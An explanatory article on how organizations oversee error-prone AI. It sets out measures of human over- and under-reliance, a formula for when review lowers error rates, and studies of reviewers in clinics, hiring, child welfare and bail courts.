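# When organizations adopt error-prone AI despite known flaws, and which checks survive

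## What a human reviewer does, and how reliance on AI is measured

Insurers, hospitals, welfare agencies and software companies use AI to make or draft decisions that employees used to make alone. These systems make mistakes, and the organizations that run them generally know it. The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output before the organization acts on it. Research on how well people supervise machines began decades ago in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the same problem now arises in office work.

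A health insurer might use an AI system to read each claim and recommend payment or denial. A claims examiner then looks for errors, such as a billing code that does not fit the treatment. The examiner also supplies facts that the system lacks. For example, a call to the clinic may reveal that the patient had a second scan because the first one failed. The examiner can reject the recommendation. Having an examiner also means that somebody is accountable if the insurer wrongly denies a claim.

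A review role is a job or step in which a person checks a decision or product and can stop, change or escalate it before it takes effect. Escalating means passing the case to another reviewer instead of settling it oneself. An override is a human decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

An insurer could cut the examiner's time for phone calls, or discourage overrides, and still put the examiner's name on every denial. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, treats override authority as a formal right but adds that its practical effect depends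 on whether the institution will accept the consequences of an override.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Human oversight comes in three forms. In the first, a person approves each case before it goes out. In the second, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. In the third, a person audits finished work, for example by checking a random share of decisions (a sampling audit). An audit comes too late to affect the cases it covers, so an auditor does not hold a review role in the sense above, but the findings can change how the system handles later cases.

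One hospital can use all three kinds of review. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on an individual patient, a clinical safety officer monitors its results across many patients for performance drift, and a senior radiologist audits past decisions.

People often call the first form "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to aviation, where the human's job was to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where it was to authorize consequential actions, and to machine learning, where it was to provide feedback for training.

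*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight more strictly. An overseer must stand outside the decision process and be able to correct it, so a person whose click is required to produce a decision is part of the process. On this account, someone who approves every case without judging any is not overseeing, and a monitor who can really intervene may protect people better. *LAAF* similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, which questions the evidence and reasoning. It warns that case-by-case approval becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently enough. Monitoring has a weakness too, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long stretches.

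### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right, or that is better than one's own judgment. (Two tendencies that feed them, algorithm aversion and automation bias, are respectively a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that does at least as well, and the use of a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence.)

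Counting how often a reviewer agrees with the AI does not measure over-reliance. Suppose an examiner judges 100 claims alone, then sees the AI's answers. The examiner's answers match the AI's on 80 claims, and the examiner switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 20. The agreement fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is 90%, because the examiner's final answer matches the AI's on 90 of the 100 claims. The switch fraction, which counts only the initial disagreements, is 50%. Neither figure shows over-reliance, because the AI may have been right in all 10 switches.

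To find out, a researcher needs three things for each case: the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the truth. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the outcomes that matter for a two-way choice:

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

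The table leaves out cases in which the person and the AI independently make the same mistake, and researchers disagree about whether to count these as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used an older method that counts a shared mistake as over-reliance because the person accepted a wrong output, while another ten used a newer method that excludes it because the AI did not change the person's answer. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

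In a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. These rates can't meaningfully be added because they have different denominators. Under-reliance is a share of the occasions on which the AI could have helped, and over-reliance is a share of the occasions on which the humans were right to begin with.

A team of a person and an AI can appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much. Such teams often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, because following the AI every time would have produced a better score. Yet most of the team's errors may come from accepting bad recommendations, which is over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this by separating how often a person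 follows the AI from which cases they follow it on. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree. A person can follow the AI about as often as they should and still do badly by following it on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from failing to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, so telling participants to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

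For numerical judgments there is a finer measure. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the examiner first estimates the fair cost of a hospital stay at $8,000, the AI's estimate is $12,000, and the examiner settles on $9,000, the examiner has moved $1,000 of the $4,000 toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means the examiner ignored the advice, and one means the examiner adopted it fully. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero, so these cases can't show how much the examiner relied on the AI. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people moved past the advice in about 6% of cases, and it follows the common practice of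 recording those cases as 1.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The sensible weight on advice is about 50% when the two estimates are independent and equally good, so people tend to rely too much on their own first guess.

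However, the average weight people give to advice can hide how they use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of colors in a display with a machine's recommendation, and most averaged the recommendation with their own estimate. A claims examiner who must either pay or deny a claim can't average in this way.

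### The arithmetic of review

Most of these measures require the reviewer's answer before seeing the AI's output, which 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected. Workplaces often don't collect it, because the AI's recommendation is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the file. Two other rates can be calculated from just the AI's output, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes.

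Let *p* be the AI's error rate. After review, two kinds of error remain: AI errors that the reviewer missed, and good outputs that the reviewer spoiled. The error rate after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

With an AI that errs on 5% of cases and a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs, this comes to 2% plus 1.9%, so 3.9% of cases are still wrong. Review has helped, though less than the 60% would suggest. If the false override rate rises to 4%, the total is 5.8%, and the organization would have done better with no reviewer. Per 1,000 cases:

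| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong after review | Wrong without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 50 |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 | 50 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 4 | 20 | 24 | 10 |

Review lowers the error rate when the result is smaller than *p*, which simplifies to

pd > (1 − p)f

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. With *p* at 5% and *d* at 60%, the break-even false override rate is about 3.2%. In the last row of the table, the organization buys a better AI and keeps the same reviewer. Review then more than doubles the error rate, because there are few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil.

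The number of overrides also doesn't settle whether review is working. The reviewer in the first row overrides the AI 49 times per 1,000 cases, which nearly matches the number of AI errors, but 19 of those overrides are mistakes. A count of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, even if the documented process includes review. A high catch rate alone also proves little, since a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tests of AI skill, where giving credit only for errors found rewards suspicion.

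Real reviewers can have a false override rate far above 2%. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 people with no training in face comparison. Each person judged nine pairs that a commercial face recognition algorithm would have wrongly matched and three pairs that showed the same person. The reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches that would pass only a loose security setting, and 79% of those that would pass a strict one. They also rejected a third of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection.

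With the strict-setting figures, the condition above implies that review reduces the number of errors only if more than about 29% of the algorithm's reported matches are false. This threshold is not an estimate for any airport or police force, because the researchers deliberately chose hard pairs and hid the algorithm's verdict, which operational staff often see and may defer to. The set also contained three times as many false matches as true ones, which may have pushed people toward answering "different". The drop from 91% to 79% points to a more general problem. A stricter algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for a person to see, so *p* and *d* can fall together.

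The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. A false match that leads to an arrest is far worse than a wrongly overridden true match that sends a traveler to a second desk. The formula can reflect this difference if *pd* is multiplied by the harm from a missed error and (1 − *p*)*f* by the harm from a wrong override. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the reviewer in the second row of the table becomes worth having.

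The formula also assumes that every caught error gets corrected. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested this with clinical AI systems that work through a case in stages. After a bare rejection, the systems had resolved 26% of first errors in the hospital cases by the next checkpoint, hardly more than the 24% resolved with no intervention. A structured correction raised the figure to 74%, but new potential harm followed 28% of those corrections, compared with 19% of bare rejections.

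When reviewers can notice an error but fail to fix it, *d* must be the chance of noticing an error multiplied by the chance of then fixing it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment review in the US food-benefit program, treats the two chances separately. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so only 64% of detectable errors get fixed. If the examiner in the first row of the table notices 60% of errors but fixes only 80% of those, the error rate after review is 4.5% instead of 3.9%.

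A reviewer's catch rate can also change from task to task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent through a series of tasks, and some of its work contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct that confidence.

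Workload also affects how well people review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the time that proper review requires with the time available. If 1,000 claims a week need six minutes each, an insurer needs 100 hours of examiner time. If AI doubles the number of claims and the staff stays the same, examiners must skip half the claims or rush all of them. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut an examiner's hours per application led to less searching, more grants and weaker patents.

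An organization may not notice the decline, because it sees mainly the errors that its reviewers catch. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%. Recorded errors drop from 30 to 15, while missed errors rise from 20 to 35. A manager who relies on the record would conclude that the AI had improved.

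## Why people reject good advice and accept bad advice

Researchers first studied under-reliance mostly with forecasting tasks, and over-reliance mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### Losing confidence after an error

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are older than today's language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. Participants who watched the algorithm make forecasts before choosing had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

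Every forecaster of uncertain events is sometimes wrong, so even a useful forecasting tool can lose its users' trust. An examiner who sees the AI misread three bills in a week may start to distrust it on all the others. It would be sensible to compare the AI's errors with the number of bills the examiner would have misread alone, but nobody tracks that number.

People are more forgiving of an algorithm's flaws when they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which people earned money for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when they could make only very small adjustments. An override button may therefore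 make employees more willing to use a system without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Participants received identical numerical advice in both cases, for tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph or forecasting a song's rank in the charts. The effect shrank when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also smaller among professional forecasters, who discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result.

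The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after watching it err, while Logg's participants had no record of mistakes by theirs. The alternative to the algorithm also matters, since people may prefer the algorithm to a stranger's opinion and still prefer their own judgment to both.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. If either condition fails, people tend to prefer a human. Because this preference depends on how capable people believe the AI is, they can favor a bad system as easily as they can reject a good one.

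Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found that consumers were mildly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It describes this resistance as context-dependent, quick to change and often an artifact of how researchers study it. Neither average shows how a claims examiner will behave. Most of these studies measure preferences, and a person who prefers a human isn't necessarily under-relying on AI. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, adds that some people refuse AI on principle, out of concern for dignity or personal agency, and that researchers shouldn't automatically call this irrational.

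There is less evidence on how stakes affect checking. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people supervising a coding agent, 12 regular AI users said they checked important work more closely, accepted low-stakes output more readily, and checked less under time pressure. These are self-reports, and several participants admitted noticing a lapse only after something went wrong.

### Experts who discount good advice

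People can also come to rely too little on an AI that makes no mistakes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the session went on.

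The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own opinion. When the AI gave no advice on some decisions, the self-described experts accepted more of the advice they did get. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less, perhaps because they had wanted help with every decision. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI because weighing its input was too much work.

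Even experts who use the AI can combine its advice badly with their own knowledge. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

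Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds of disease to four to one, or 80%. The AI also gives four to one because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats these as separate evidence multiplies them and gets sixteen to one, or 94%, when the probability should still be 80%. Radiologists can therefore trust the AI too little in general and still become too confident when its result matches their own.

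Early trials with language models showed a similar failure to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

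Later findings are somewhat better than that result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement, and work suggesting that physicians gain more when they get AI training or a workflow built around collaboration.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of over-reliance. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, as when a claims examiner overlooks a duplicate bill that the AI did not flag. In an error of commission, the system gives a wrong instruction and the person follows it, as when an examiner denies a valid claim on the AI's recommendation even though a note in the file supports payment.

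In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments to monitor, while others also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students without it did. They also followed wrong instructions from the aid, even though instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

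In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and explained it mainly by attention. A person with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them, and it is sensible to pay less attention to a system that nearly always works. The habit does no harm until the system fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed it. They also described people who looked at the contradicting information and still failed to take it in. A log showing that an examiner opened a file therefore doesn't prove that the examiner checked it.

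The coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* is a modern test of whether people account for what a check omits. The 36 programmers knew that the automated tests covered only basic functions. In 71 tasks, the agent's code passed those tests but contained a hidden defect. The programmers failed to resolve the defect in 43 of these tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

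Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A clearer display of an AI agent's work doesn't necessarily help people judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reading an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large consequences. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

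### Professionals given wrong AI advice

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to give professionals advice known to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, before language models entered clinics. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

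| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the AI and chose its errors, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how a real screening program performs.

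*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

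The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases with good advice, so if all the harm fell on the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

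The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support helped a great deal, but incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that AI explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

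Evidence from real clinics is less alarming so far. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in which some physicians saw patients with a chatbot's help. A classifier did hardly better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, so physicians apparently did not copy its assessments wholesale. But the test did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians caught.

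### Why better AI can weaken checking

A better AI makes fewer errors, and people are worse at finding errors when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes decades of research showing that human monitors' detection declines as signals become rarer and monitoring goes on longer. Psychologists call the decline with rarity the prevalence effect. A reviewer who expects few errors demands stronger evidence before calling something an error, so the catch rate and the false override rate both fall.

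*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured the effect in people labeling images. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half the targets when only 10% of images contained one. AI errors in an office may be much rarer than that. Combining several people's judgments raised the miss rate, because they all tended to miss targets. For example, if each of seven reviewers independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 71%.

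Incentives push in the same direction. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who decides on job candidates with help from an AI. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the AI is. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the AI for free, or spend effort and find the right answer for certain. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort costs *C*. It therefore pays to check only when the AI's chance of being wrong about this candidate is at least *C*. A more precise AI produces more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. The AI also makes fewer mistakes on the unchecked ones, and either effect can be the larger. With *C* at 0.1, the model gives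 these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates left unchecked | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

In the model, improving the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% raises the number of wrong decisions by more than half because the recruiter checks its advice less. The recruiter is acting rationally because, leaving aside blame and rewards, the saved effort is worth more to them than avoiding the extra mistakes. But the employer bears those mistakes and gets none of the saved effort. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes so few mistakes that the missing checks hardly matter.

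The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Under that assumption, algorithm aversion helps, because people who underestimate the AI check its recommendations more. Real recruiters also reject good recommendations, and Dell'Acqua's experiment shows how much this matters.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job, solely on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time. The two imperfect AIs were prediction algorithms that software engineers had built for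 an earlier experiment, not language models.

The recruiters knew their AI's approximate accuracy. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted toward the results and came without feedback. The main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Adding the estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI gives:

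| Assigned AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

This study is weak evidence that a worse AI can produce better decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.5). A second measure also gave credit for confidence in right answers, on a scale from 1 to 10. On this measure, the 75% AI improved scores by about 0.3 points and the 85% AI by about 0.1, a difference of borderline statistical significance (*p* of 0.05 or 0.06).

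The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, although they did not open significantly more of its sections. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. So the weaker AI made people more careful than they would have been alone, and the good AI didn't make them less careful.

Rough estimates from the averages suggest that recruiters with the 75% AI corrected about nine in ten of its errors, while those with the 85% AI corrected only about half. This fits the idea that people pay less attention as AI improves. But the recruiters also wrongly changed about 31% of the weaker AI's correct recommendations and 22% of the stronger one's. Those with the 85% AI would have made far better decisions by always following it. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time,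 but they still wrongly overrode it on 15% of applications.

The recruiters therefore both over-relied and under-relied on the same AI. Experienced recruiters were more inclined to follow their own judgment. The 75%-accurate AI raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but the perfect AI raised it by only 10.9 points, compared with 16.8. An employer choosing among these arrangements would have done best to use the strongest available AI without a recruiter, unless recruiters knew something about the candidates that the AI did not.

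Studies with language models suggest the same decline in attention but don't yet establish it. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The programmers caught a smaller share of defects after a single correct task, but this finding is tentative because overall they resolved 39% of hidden defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% after.

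### The same wrong grade with two labels

A reviewer may also judge an error differently depending on who supposedly made it and whom it hurts. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8, while in the lenient version one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair grade.

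| Proposed grade of 5 | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after statistical adjustment when the grade was too harsh, so teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague when the mistake hurt the student. The label had no detectable effect when the grade was too lenient, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

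Whether a mistake is attributed to an AI or a person accounts for a small part of the problem. Even when teachers were told that a colleague had made the mistake, their grades were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one, although the correct answers were marked in front of them. The proposed grade influenced their judgment regardless of who had proposed it. If an organization had a person propose the initial grade instead of an AI, its reviewers would still miss much of the error.

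Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to a strict AI seeming competent. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers rated the AI's competence only after they had graded, and they rated it below the colleague's in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. The extra deference appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Employers might well pick these people to supervise an AI.

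## What overrides achieve in courts, hiring, child welfare and clinics

Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have made better decisions by always following the stronger AI, and similar results are common in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

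The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options and the combination fell short by 0.27 standard deviations. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone. When the AI alone was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews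 were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than letting the AI decide. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more of these tasks.

In real work, some overrides rest on private information, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer has and the system lacks. A claims examiner, for example, may be able to phone the clinic, while a person looking at a photograph of a bird has only what the AI can also see. Other overrides are noise, the result of mistaken or inconsistent judgment, and others come from private motives, such as wanting to avoid an awkward conversation. In the review formula, good private information raises the catch rate without raising the false override rate, while noise adds errors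 to cases the AI had right.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how much staff can protect people from a system's errors when they have information the system lacks. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses government records about the family and shows a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

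Some of the scores were wrong because the tool's database queries sometimes returned zeros where the records held real entries. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a case across the mandatory threshold. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made.

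Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but among cases whose correct score fell in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Even so, staff decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on the screen. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that belonged in the mandatory range at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

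Staff were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases with that label. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

The visits that followed support the staff's judgment about the underestimated cases. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This doesn't prove that the children were in danger, because the social workers belonged to the same system and may have shared its assumptions.

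Hotline staff had heard the call and could look up the family in a data system that still held the correct entries, while the faulty score reflected neither. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

Staff could avoid the fault's effects without noticing it, and they may well not have noticed it, because the tool showed neither its inputs nor its reasons. Someone who forms a view from the call and the records can reach the right decision even when the score is wrong. This protection depends on staff continuing to examine the case itself. The study can't show which of the staff's advantages mattered most, because nobody assigned the wrong scores at random.

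### Judges who override risk scores

Overrides are harder to evaluate in court because a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back for the hearing. Researchers call this selective feedback, which means people see outcomes for only some of their decisions. Comparing the released defendants isn't enough, because judges released them partly for looking safe.

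*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released some defendants similar to those whom strict judges detained, and the researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge could otherwise appear to predict misconduct well simply by detaining more people.

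The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher with these overrides than if the judges had followed the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random.

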